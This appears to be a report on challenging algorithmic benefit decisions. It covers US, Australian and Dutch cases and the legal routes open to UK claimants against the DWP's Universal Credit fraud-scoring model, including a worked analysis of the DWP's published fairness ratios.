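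Victoria Legal Aid, the state's public legal aid body, sought a ruling from the Federal Court. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019. The government then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case that June, for Deanna Amato. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and days later it agreed to a court order that Amato's debt was invalid.

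By then the scheme had run for about four years. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a later class action settlement, recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. A private law firm ran the class action, which secured A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, about the legality of averaging.

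### The Netherlands: who was in the lawyers' files

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal came to light through ordinary casework. In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to several hundred parents who used one childminding agency, which it suspected of fraud. Many of the parents had a Turkish or other migration background. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented some of them and saw that the authority was making the same accusations without individual evidence. It also demanded that parents repay whole years of benefit over small errors such as a missing signature, and the highest administrative court allowed this until 2019.

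González Pérez's files also contained signs that the tax authority had recorded the second nationality of parents who were Dutch citizens. This suggested discrimination, although the authority had first suspected these families because of their agency. Separately, the authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check, and non-Dutch nationality was one of the model's risk factors. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been discriminatory.

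In the Netherlands, parents who asked for their files received some with whole pages blacked out, so most of the evidence came from journalists, members of parliament and official inquiries. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. Officials have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensating them has taken years.

In the second Dutch case, the lawyers' files mattered even more. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant, and the student finance agency, DUO, checked whether they really did. From 2012 a simple algorithm gave higher scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents. Staff chose whom to investigate from the resulting list, and inspectors visited addresses and spoke to neighbours.

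In June 2023 journalists from the investigative platform Investico and two news organisations published what they had learned from lawyers representing accused students. Across several hundred cases, about 97% of the students had a migration background.

Like other casework evidence, the figure covered only people who had sought help, and these lawyers might have attracted clients from particular communities, but it was enough to justify investigating. Later studies for DUO, which included students who had never seen a lawyer, found that its checks did fall disproportionately on students with a migration background, even though nationality was not one of the algorithm's inputs. The IMA had been reassured about Universal Credit advances because nationality was not an input there either. The minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside €61 million to repay more than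 10,000 students.

### Does access to evidence win cases?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) compares 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 by how much evidence the challengers obtained. "Full" access meant having the input data, the outputs and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. Among finished cases, challengers with full or partial access succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). Whether the organisation had given a good explanation made almost no difference to whether they succeeded.

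Stewart lists 30 cases under government benefits.

| Evidence the challengers obtained | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Stewart calls the findings "diagnostic rather than causal" and does not conclude that a claimant who gets the evidence will win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, judges may grant disclosure more readily to strong claims, and challengers may drop a case when the documents reveal nothing wrong. Any of these would produce a high success rate even if the documents had no effect on the outcome.

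The coding adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Strong cases therefore tend to count as having access. Stewart's text also cites three failed cases, including one against the retailer Macy's, as examples of losing despite access, but the case tables list all three as having no access. One researcher did all the coding, although a repeat coding of 50 cases matched the original on access 94% of the time.

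Seventeen of the 28 cases without access are also unfinished. If all 17 succeeded and every unfinished case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the gap depends on the 11 finished cases without access.

The benefits category is broad too. Five of the 12 successes with full access concern school exam grades, the Post Office's accounting software (twice), child protection and a New York law on hiring tools. A sixth is Indiana's claim against IBM, its own contractor. Only the other six resemble challenges by or for claimants, including the Arkansas, Idaho, Robodebt and Dutch childcare cases.

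A better test is to ask, for the cases told above, whether access came before the success and whether the success depended on it.

| Case | When outsiders saw inside | What brought the main change |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | During the lawsuits, from 2016 | Rulings on poor notice to claimants and the public, with press pressure |
| Idaho | Within weeks of suing in 2012 | A 2016 ruling that the formula was unreliable |
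| Robodebt | Mostly through the 2022–23 royal commission | A 2019 concession that averaging could not prove a debt |
| Dutch childcare benefit | In pieces, up to the 2020 inquiry | Press and parliamentary pressure |
| Dutch student grants | After the press reports of 2023 | The pattern in lawyers' files, then official studies |

Idaho is the only case in which the advocates clearly needed to see the system in order to win. In Arkansas, disclosure exposed the error over cerebral palsy and embarrassed the state, but the judges ruled on notice. For Robodebt, Stewart's entry cites the royal commission, which finished more than three years after the government had conceded, so the fullest access came after the challenge had succeeded. Judging by these cases, I think access matters most when the dispute is about whether a formula is accurate, and much less when the whole approach is unlawful and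 a claimant's letter is enough to show it.

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes on subjects ranging from exam grading to facial recognition. They drew on an AI incident database, two academic collections and news reports, and stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing new. They acknowledge that this method favours disputes that received publicity. The sample is useful for seeing how disputes unfold, but it can't be used to estimate how often challenges succeed.

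Five of the 43 disputes are about benefits or care: Arkansas, Idaho, the Dutch childcare scandal, Missouri's Medicaid rules and a cash assistance scheme in Jordan. In all five, affected people worked with public-interest groups, but a regulator or oversight body joined them only in the Dutch case. The five disputes lasted between 5 and more than 14 years, whereas 13 of the other 38 ended within a year. Pi and colleagues suggest that institutions give way quickly when the harm is obvious and they have a cheap alternative, as the UK government did when it replaced its A-level algorithm with teachers' grades.

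They also treat enforcement as a separate stage, which can take longer than winning. Idaho is the clearest example. Stewart counts the case as a success, but Pi and colleagues list it as unfinished in 2026 because the state had not fully put the promised replacement in place.

Missouri may be the best evidence that giving advocates access to the rules helps. The state published its new rules for deciding who qualified for Medicaid care before using them. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the state delayed the change. By October 2024 it had switched to the new rules, and the loss of coverage has been less severe than early projections suggested. This is only one case, and the projections may have been too pessimistic. But advocates in Missouri could test the rules before anyone had lost care, while those in the other cases could start only after people had been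 harmed.

### What the lawyers had

American lawyers rely heavily on discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The Arkansas lawyers used it to obtain the admission about lost data, and the Idaho lawyers used it to get a working copy of the spreadsheet. A UK adviser can ask the First-tier Tribunal to order the release of a missing document in one person's appeal, but judicial review, the usual way to challenge a whole system, rarely involves disclosure on that scale. An adviser is also unlikely to be able to question a DWP official under oath about who understands the model.

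Expert witnesses were just as important in Idaho, where the lawyers already had the formula but still could not say what was wrong with it. The expense varies a lot. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, a judge ordered Arkansas to repay $8,007.30 that Legal Aid had spent on the federal case, about a fifth of what Idaho's experts cost. Few UK advice services could afford even the smaller sum for one client's case, and none could expect to do so regularly.

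Class actions let a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Idaho's covered everyone in or applying to the programme, and Australia's won money for people who had never complained. UK benefits law has no close equivalent, and after Johnson other claimants at first had to ask for the correction themselves. But Congress has barred federally funded legal aid offices from bringing class actions since 1996, so the difference between the UK and the US is smaller than it looks. Arkansas's lawyers sued for seven named people in state court and still stopped the algorithm for everyone, so class actions matter most for getting money back.

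US advocates have also started to share what they learn. In 2020, Legal Aid of Arkansas received many calls about unpaid unemployment benefits. Its lawyers knew the state had told a reporter that it was using an algorithm, and they told the privacy group EPIC that their earlier work made this "a red flag". According to Upturn's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations*, Legal Aid of Arkansas now works with the National Health Law Program and Upturn, a technology policy group, in the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which keeps a library of cases for other advocates.

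The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's latest work is on Medicaid eligibility systems. From January 2027, a federal law passed in 2025 will require many people to report work to keep their cover, and states must change their systems to handle this. In *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026), the hub warns that millions could lose cover through red tape or administrative errors, on top of the millions likely to lose it under the rules themselves. The guide is for the officials who run the systems and includes advice on holding vendors to account. It was published in January 2026, a year before the requirement begins, whereas in Arkansas and Idaho the advocates saw the software only after it had cut people's care.

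## What can a claimant or adviser challenge in law?

A claimant in the UK can appeal if the DWP's software gets a payment wrong, but not against a risk score, a referral for checks or a suspension. Advisers can use judicial review, data protection rights, freedom of information and equality law to address some of the problems that appeals don't cover. These routes often take longer, and the answers are usually incomplete.

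### Which outputs carry a right of appeal

Claimants can appeal against decisions about their claim or award, such as a decision that wrongly leaves out the carer element. Neither a fraud score nor the referral it triggers is a decision about entitlement.

Regulations also bar appeals against some decisions that cost people money immediately. *Schedule 3 Decisions against which no appeal lies*, part of the 2013 regulations on benefit decisions, covers suspensions and payments on account. CPAG (2026) explains in a template letter for advisers that a Universal Credit advance is legally a payment on account.

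| Output | Right of appeal | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong monthly award | Yes, after mandatory reconsideration | Rarely needed |
| Award ended, or overpayment found | Yes, after mandatory reconsideration | Judicial review of the choice to recover the money |
| Advance refused or too small | No | Reconsideration, then judicial review |
| Payments suspended | No | Ask the DWP to lift it, then judicial review |
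| Referral or risk score | No | Data access request, complaint, or a challenge to the whole system |

In its public record of the Advances model, the DWP states that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard". This is wrong for refused advances. The charity Turn2us, in *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?* (2026), correctly tells claimants that they can ask for a reconsideration but cannot appeal against a refusal or the amount. The DWP may have used "appeal" loosely, but a claimant who relied on the record could waste weeks on an appeal that the tribunal has no power to hear.

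An adviser helping with a refused advance could start from the legal test, which is fairly generous. The DWP can pay if the person seems likely to qualify for the benefit and is in financial need, which CPAG explains as a serious risk of damage to the health or safety of the claimant or their family. A caseworker who insists on conclusive proof of every fact may therefore be asking for too much. But the DWP has discretion, so meeting the test does not guarantee a payment.

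### One claim under review

The High Court judgment in *Kiraly v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a review. On 12 March 2025 the DWP's Enhanced Review Team selected Aniko Kiraly's Universal Credit claim. The Public Law Project understands that this team handles claims flagged by the DWP's fraud intelligence unit, but the judge's chronology gives no reason for the selection.

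The team asked Kiraly to prove that she had returned from a trip to France in August 2022, more than two years earlier. It also asked for photographs of her at home holding a dated newspaper. She sent much of the evidence but said that her sister had handled the tickets and that agoraphobia stopped her taking photographs outside. The DWP suspended her payments on 17 April. On 23 May it ended her award with effect from August 2022 and told her it had overpaid her about £53,500.

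The DWP had some grounds for doubt. Kiraly told an interviewer that her landlord had evicted her in October 2022 from the address on her claim, and she would not let the DWP speak to the landlord. An appeal would test whether doubts like these justified the decision. The last two columns of the table show what an adviser could expect to find in the appeal papers.

| Step | What the claimant learned | Likely to be in the papers | Likely to be missing |
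|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, 12 March | Which evidence to send | The requests and her replies | Why the team chose this claim |
| Suspension, 17 April | That her evidence was not good enough | Perhaps the letter, as background | Any check on whether it would cause hardship |
| Award ended, 23 May | The decision and the debt, with reasons on 2 June | The decision, evidence and interview transcript | Little that bears on entitlement |
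| Reconsideration, 15 September | Detailed reasons and how to appeal | The notice | How often similar selections turn out to be mistaken |

Kiraly had asked for the reconsideration on 3 June, so she waited 15 weeks for a notice that would let her appeal. By then she had gone to the High Court. The judge started from the rule that the court will generally refuse judicial review if an appeal would be an adequate remedy. An appeal could deal with much of Kiraly's complaint, because a tribunal can consider new evidence about a claimant's circumstances at the time of the decision. But the tribunal could not decide whether it was fair for the DWP to select her claim.

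The reconsideration stage can also block an appeal. In *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), the DWP had declined to issue a reconsideration notice because a "policy issue" was involved, and the First-tier Tribunal rejected the claimant's appeal because there was no notice. The Upper Tribunal allowed the claimant's challenge, finding that the DWP had in effect considered the request. An adviser should also check whether the original decision notice properly explained the need for a reconsideration. If it did not, the claimant can appeal directly, according to a ruling quoted by CPAG.

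### What a tribunal can order the DWP to produce

The DWP must send the tribunal the documents it holds that are relevant to the case. If something is missing, the tribunal can order the DWP or anyone else to provide it, and can restrict the DWP's part in the proceedings if the DWP does not comply. In principle, this is the strongest power available to a claimant without a lawyer.

It is weak because it covers only "relevant" material. The tribunal decides whether the claimant was entitled to the money, and a model's estimate that they might not be is poor evidence either way, so a judge would probably see no reason to order the DWP to produce it. Data matching is different, because the DWP may rely on the match. If the DWP says that a bank record shows undeclared savings, the record is evidence, and an adviser can ask for its source, date and the name on the account.

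An adviser can also make the DWP identify the law behind a decision. In the 2024 case *RA v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the critical issue for the Upper Tribunal was whether the DWP had lawfully decided that there was an overpayment. That question has to come before any argument about repayment.

### Suspensions and judicial review

The DWP may suspend payments whenever there is a question about whether someone qualifies. It must resume them once satisfied that the money is due, but the regulations set no deadline for resolving the question. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K called this a "catch-22" in Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*, because claimants cannot formally challenge a suspension while waiting for a decision.

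Advisers can cite the DWP's own instructions to staff when challenging a suspension. Under the *Suspension and termination guide* (2015), staff need "clear, genuine evidence" before suspending payments. In the guide's example, an anonymous letter saying that a jobseeker works on a market stall is not enough on its own, but a fraud investigator's visit to the stall would be. Staff must not suspend payments if it would cause hardship, and claimants do not have to prove hardship. A different decision maker should look at the suspension again within a month.

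A risk score is hard to fit into that example. It draws on many past cases, so it is probably better founded than an anonymous accusation, but it does not mean anybody has seen this claimant do anything wrong. Public bodies must follow their published guidance unless they have a good reason not to, so an adviser can ask what evidence the DWP had besides the flag. The guide is old and mostly concerns earlier benefits, but the Public Law Project relied on it for Universal Credit in 2024.

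Claimants must start a judicial review promptly and normally within three months. Most advisers will only ever write the letter sent before a judicial review starts. CPAG describes this letter as a possible "quick win" against decisions that claimants cannot appeal. Its *Judicial review template letter* deals with one kind of suspension, for certain people waiting for a decision on settled status. If the DWP concedes, the client gets paid, but the court makes no ruling and the practice can continue.

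A court judgment can change the practice being challenged. In January 2025 the High Court ruled that the DWP's scheme for deducting alleged rent arrears from Universal Credit was unlawful. Garden Court North's *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* reports that this was because claimants had no say before deductions began. The judge did not need to examine any code to reach that conclusion.

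### When the law treats a decision as automated

Until February 2026, the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions included decisions that other laws authorised. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule. Organisations can now make most such decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

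These safeguards apply only to decisions made with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The new safeguards seem to cover the monthly Universal Credit calculation, since the software usually completes it without staff looking at the result. Counsel notes that the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that a human remains responsible for them. The safeguards add least here, however, because the claimant can already appeal against the calculation, and an appeal is the best tool an adviser has.

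The safeguards are harder to apply to the Advances model. The DWP calls human intervention the "ultimate safeguard", and the caseworker who decides does not see the score. No human is involved in the referral, so an adviser could argue that the referral is the automated decision. The DWP would reply that a median delay of one day is not a significant effect. That is reasonable for the typical claimant, but less so for someone who waits a fortnight with no money for food.

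In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. UK courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it. It is also hard to apply to the DWP's system, because the score determines who gets checked but is not passed to the person who decides the outcome. The DWP might also argue that fraud checks come under separate data protection rules for law enforcement, which have wider exemptions.

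### Asking for one's own data

Claimants can ask the DWP for the personal data it holds about them for free, and it normally has a month to reply. One such request produced the two-column comparison of old and new awards that claimants cannot see online. A vague request may bring back only letters the client already has, so it is better to ask specifically for internal notes, staff tasks and any record of a referral.

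An exemption in the Data Protection Act 2018 closely fits fraud-scoring models. It lets a government department withhold the classification that a risk assessment system has given someone, if the system is for detecting unlawful claims on public money and disclosure would stop it working effectively. Claimants also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision, but this right is aimed at solely automated decisions, so it is open to the same argument about human involvement.

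Even a complete reply would cover only one person. It might show that the model flagged a 62-year-old, but not whether it flags 62-year-olds too often.

### Freedom of information

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request statistics and documents about the system. The DWP can refuse on several grounds, and it sometimes switches between them. When someone asked about its risk model for advances fraud, it first cited the exemption for preventing and detecting crime. During the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) investigation, it switched to the cost limit, which lets a department refuse a request that would take too long to answer. The ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023) accepted the cost argument but found that the DWP had not properly advised the requester.

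The ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) let the DWP use the crime exemption to withhold details of its machine learning models for detecting Universal Credit fraud. But in September 2025 the ICO (2025) ordered the DWP to disclose a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the government's public register, rejecting its argument that it could withhold the list because it intended to publish the information later.

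Winning an appeal does not always produce the document either. In *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a claimant representing himself had asked how the DWP chose the order in which it moved people from older benefits to Universal Credit. The First-tier Tribunal allowed his appeal because the DWP did hold more information, but according to Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner*, it also found that the cost of providing it exceeded the limit. A narrower request, for one document or one quarter's figures, would be less likely to exceed the limit.

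The slowest case was also one of the most informative. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch requested the data protection impact assessments for the DWP's fraud intelligence unit, which record the risks of using personal data. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in March 2026, almost four years later (*Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, 2026). The delay was partly due to the judge's ill health. Hurfurt had already obtained redacted versions in 2023, and the DWP released risk scores and some further text during the hearing. By the time of the ruling, it had released most of the assessment that covers the Advances model. The DWP's form for these assessments includes an instruction to "use plain, simple language", but the tribunal thought that the documents explained risk poorly and contained a lot of material that did not belong in them.

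### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The DWP told the Hurfurt tribunal that its main worry was organised crime. It gave the example of five people who used fake documents to claim £53.9 million between 2016 and 2021. When the DWP rejected a claim, they tried again until one got through. A group like that could presumably benefit from a list of the model's inputs. The tribunal accepted that criminals change their behaviour when they know where the checks are, and compared them to a thief who avoids areas with cameras. It also accepted that harmless-looking details can become useful when combined.

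There was less evidence that this had happened. Nothing suggested that the fraudsters in either of the DWP's two examples had used its data or known how it processed data. One witness did not know whether criminals had exchanged non-public information about DWP systems, because another team handled that. The panel did not give the DWP's opinion significant weight, but it heard some evidence in private and still found that the risk was real.

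The strongest reply is that this risk comes from publishing the model's inputs and threshold, and much less from publishing its results. A fraudster would gain little from knowing that caseworkers refused 30% of referrals, or that the model referred older claimants too often, since claimants cannot change their age. The DWP's conduct supports this distinction. It published detailed fairness results in 2025, although the Public Law Project reported that it had withheld earlier ones because they might "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". That does not prove publication was harmless, but the DWP evidently came to think the risk was acceptable.

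Big Brother Watch adds that the DWP now withholds details it once released, and has treated even the programming language as too sensitive to disclose. If earlier releases had helped criminals, the DWP should be able to show the harm. It might reply that it cannot, because fraudsters do not explain where they got their ideas.

The Hurfurt ruling also depended on the rule that a release under the Freedom of Information Act is a release to everyone, without conditions. The tribunal therefore could not give the documents to a responsible auditor and keep them from a criminal. It pointed to the ICO and the National Audit Office as the bodies that check compliance. An independent service would need a separate legal right to see the model in confidence, and could then tell a claimant only part of what it had found.

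The tribunal's comments on bias call for some caution because it said that the DWP does not process data "with reference to protected characteristics", but the National Audit Office later reported that age is an input to the Advances model. The ruling concerned the position in May 2022 and sets no precedent for later requests.

### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty requires public bodies to give proper consideration to eliminating discrimination. It applies to how the DWP designs and runs its software, even when a human makes the final decision. In Bridges, the leading case on software, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached the duty when it used live facial recognition. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this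 did not relieve the police of their duty.

The DWP has done more than the police had. Its February 2024 analysis of the Advances model, released to the Public Law Project under freedom of information, found "statistically significant" disparities for every characteristic it tested. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* lists these as age, disability, marital status and nationality. The DWP redacted which age groups and nationalities were affected, and did not test race or sex. It planned to repeat the analysis every quarter. If it has done so, there should be a series of results that an adviser can request by date.

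The duty is mainly about process. A department that tests its model thoroughly, finds a disparity and gives good reasons for continuing may still comply. Individuals can enforce the duty only through judicial review, and they get no compensation for a breach. A claimant who thinks the model has discriminated against them can bring a separate claim in the county court, but would need evidence about how the model treats other people.

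### Two attempts to challenge the software

In 2021 the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began working with Foxglove, a legal campaign group, to investigate the DWP's fraud algorithm, which they suspected of unfairly targeting disabled people. They planned to go to court, but after three years they closed the case without suing. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, the DWP said that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score, that a caseworker reviews every case without seeing the score, and that caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. The DWP also said that it does not use the score in any other fraud work.

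Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm's decisions were not leading to unfair targeting of disabled people for fraud investigations. Foxglove was fair to publish a finding against its own case, and the coalition offered refunds to donors. But the DWP's answers mostly concern what happens after a referral, and do not show whether disabled people are more likely to end up in the caseworker's queue, as the coalition had first suspected. The DWP's 2024 analysis found a disparity for disability, but the redactions hid its direction.

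Foxglove also suspects that other DWP algorithms treat disabled people unfairly, and reports that the head of Universal Credit said "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". This is true in the statistical sense that a model must treat some claims as riskier than others, but it doesn't settle whether the model should refer disabled claimants more often than equally honest claimants who aren't disabled.

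In its letter of April 2024, which the Public Law Project wrote, the Work Rights Centre challenged the suspension of Universal Credit payments and the use of the Advances model to select requests for checks. It gave eight grounds, including failure to follow published guidance, secrecy, discrimination and breaches of data protection law. It asked the DWP to disclose its risk factors, training data and equality assessments, and to restore payments that the DWP had suspended through automation. On secrecy, it cited a 2018 case that the Legal Aid Agency lost because the agency would not disclose an algorithm it used to calculate fee offers.

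Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, had already conceded part of the argument about suspensions when he told MPs that January, "We used to suspend all the cases and now we don't suspend," as Big Issue reported. The DWP insisted that staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error, but that does not address the complaint that payments stopped before anyone had made that decision. The letter cited a DWP figure of 425,510 suspensions by the Enhanced Review Team between May 2020 and March 2023. The team suspended Kiraly's payments about five weeks after asking for evidence, which fits the change Couling described, although one case is not enough to confirm it.

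The discrimination ground was weaker on the evidence then available. Most of the centre's clients with suspended payments were Bulgarian, but the centre is a charity that works with migrants, so its clients were not typical of claimants generally. The letter said its evidence was limited because the DWP had failed to publish figures. The DWP had said that it could not readily count suspensions because the data were spread across different systems. If so, it would also have struggled to check whether suspensions fell unfairly on one group, which strengthens the equality duty ground.

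That summer the Public Law Project was still exchanging letters with the DWP and asking advisers for more cases. No published judgment seems to have followed. The IMA's investigation, which the letter also mentioned, has since closed.

In both disputes the DWP relied on the fact that a human makes the decision. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine decides who gets benefits, but it does little to answer the claim that the machine sends the wrong people for checks. A future challenge would probably do better to lead with the equality duty and the DWP's own fairness figures, which were not public when either dispute began.

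### The rights in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not bind the DWP, but it contains a right that UK claimants lack. If a public body bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects someone's rights, that person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The decision need not be solely automated, so a caseworker's sign-off would not be enough to avoid the duty. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a national regulator, though the regulator does not have to settle their individual case.

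Claimants in the EU will presumably have to wait to make much use of the right to an explanation. The right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. The right may also not cover a system designed like the DWP's. A caseworker who never sees the score can say that the decision was not based on the model's output, even if the claimant would have been paid automatically without that output.

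## Can people without technical training test a fraud-scoring model?

An adviser with no technical training can check a Universal Credit payment by hand. But they cannot tell from their own clients' cases, however many they see, whether a fraud-scoring model treats one group worse than another. Testing for this requires figures on everyone the model scored, including people it did not flag, and only the DWP has them. Given those figures, a volunteer with a calculator could do most of the arithmetic.

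### Checking a payment and checking a model

An adviser can check a payment using the regulations and the claimant's own facts, without knowing what the DWP paid anybody else. They can work out that the single parent in the earlier payday example should get £1,058.45 in an ordinary month. If the statement shows £1,008.45, the parent is £50 short, and the adviser can go through the deductions and reported wages to find out why. A free online benefits calculator does the same sums and is a useful second check, though it will give a wrong answer if someone enters the wrong rent.

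Suppose instead that the model refers a 60-year-old's request for an advance, and a caseworker finds nothing wrong and pays it. The referral was a mistake, but any model that picks out suspicious requests will make some, and one mistake is no evidence that it wrongly refers 60-year-olds more often than younger people. To find out, the adviser would need to know how many people in their sixties asked for an advance, how many of them the model referred, and how many of those a caseworker refused, along with the same figures for younger people.

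The claimant probably would not know that the model had referred their request. The DWP says the median delay is one day both for requests the model refers and for those caught by its other fraud controls, so a short wait does not show whether the model or another control caused it.

### Working with the DWP's ratios

The fairness results that the DWP published for the Universal Credit Advances model in July 2025 cover requests made between April 2024 and March 2025, before the retraining that the DWP promised.

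For each group, the DWP calculated the share of requests that the model rated high risk. It also calculated the correct-referral rate, which is the share of those high-risk requests that a caseworker then refused. It divided each figure by the same figure for a comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, and their correct-referral rate was 0.97 times as high, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their correct-referral rate was 0.58 times as high.

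The tables contain only ratios, so they don't show how many people this affects. The example below therefore assumes that the model refers 2% of requests from UK nationals and that caseworkers refuse half of those. The DWP has published neither figure.

Out of 100,000 requests from UK nationals, the model then refers 2,000. Caseworkers refuse 1,000 and approve the other 1,000, which were wrongly referred. For other nationalities, the referral rate is 2.27 × 2%, or 4.54%, so the model refers 4,540 of every 100,000 requests. The correct-referral rate is 0.97 × 50%, or 48.5%, so caseworkers refuse about 2,200 and approve about 2,340.

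Someone who is not a UK national is therefore more than twice as likely to face a needless check. A caseworker would have no reason to notice, because about half the requests from each group would turn out to be good.

The next table applies the same assumptions to the DWP's other results. The comparison group has 1,000 wrong referrals in every row.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Wrong referrals per 100,000 requests |
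|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2,340 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1,320 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 880 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1,540 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3,980 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1,460 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 | 540 |

The row for illness gives some support to Foxglove's conclusion about disabled people, because the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than others. However, the DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

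### How realistic are the assumed rates?

The DWP has withheld the model's referral rate, but its own table shows that claimants aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. Because no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, the rate for people aged 35 to 44 was at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2%. The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data, and the DWP rightly advises caution about it, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and holds for that year. The assumed 2% is therefore close to the highest possible figure, at least for the 35 to 44 group.

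The assumed 50% is probably too high. Schofield told MPs that caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model in three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. Big Brother Watch says the model scores almost a million requests a year. On those figures, about 2 requests in every 1,000 are both referred and refused, but the worked example has 10 in every 1,000 for UK nationals alone. If the model does refer 2% of requests, caseworkers refuse only about 12% of its referrals. The National Audit Office reports that Targeted Case Reviews had a hit rate of 20% in 2024–25, when the DWP had expected 24%.

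People who are not UK nationals face about 2.3 times as many wrong referrals as UK nationals, whether caseworkers refuse 12% or 50% of referrals. The other comparisons change more. At 12%, claimants aged 55 to 65 have three times as many wrong referrals as the comparison group, instead of four times, and couples have slightly fewer than single people. An adviser could safely quote the nationality result without the missing rates, but not the result for couples.

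### What counts as a correct referral

The DWP counts a referral as correct if a caseworker refused the payment, but a refusal doesn't prove fraud. A referral would presumably also count as correct if a genuine claimant could not find a document in time, or gave up and borrowed from a relative. Claimants can ask the DWP to reconsider a refusal, but its fairness results do not show how many refusals it later reversed.

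A modest number of caseworker mistakes would change the results. If one in ten refusals of people who were not UK nationals were wrong, and no refusals of UK nationals were, the true correct-referral ratio would be 0.87 instead of 0.97. Such errors are plausible because recent arrivals may find it harder to prove their identity or address.

The DWP judges that the model raises "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It accepts a higher referral rate for a group if that group's referrals are also more often correct. The model failed this test for older claimants and people who are not UK nationals. It passed for couples and people with a reported illness, who were referred less often than other claimants and whose referrals were also less often correct. The DWP says nobody yet knows whether an effective fraud model could keep each group's relative referral rate identical to its relative rate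 of correct referrals at all times.

The result for couples, which the DWP called "good", shows a problem with this test. The model referred couples a little less often than single people, but their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. A gap that large is usually a sign that the model is referring too many weak cases from the group with the less accurate referrals.

The DWP's nationality test may be too harsh on its own model. If caseworkers refuse referred requests from both groups equally often, a referral is equally well founded whichever group it concerns. The higher referral rate could then reflect more doubtful requests, including ones from fraudsters who pose as foreign nationals. That is a better defence than the one the DWP offered, but it depends on caseworkers being equally accurate about both groups. Even then, a few blatant frauds in one group would raise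 its correct-referral rate and could hide many weak referrals.

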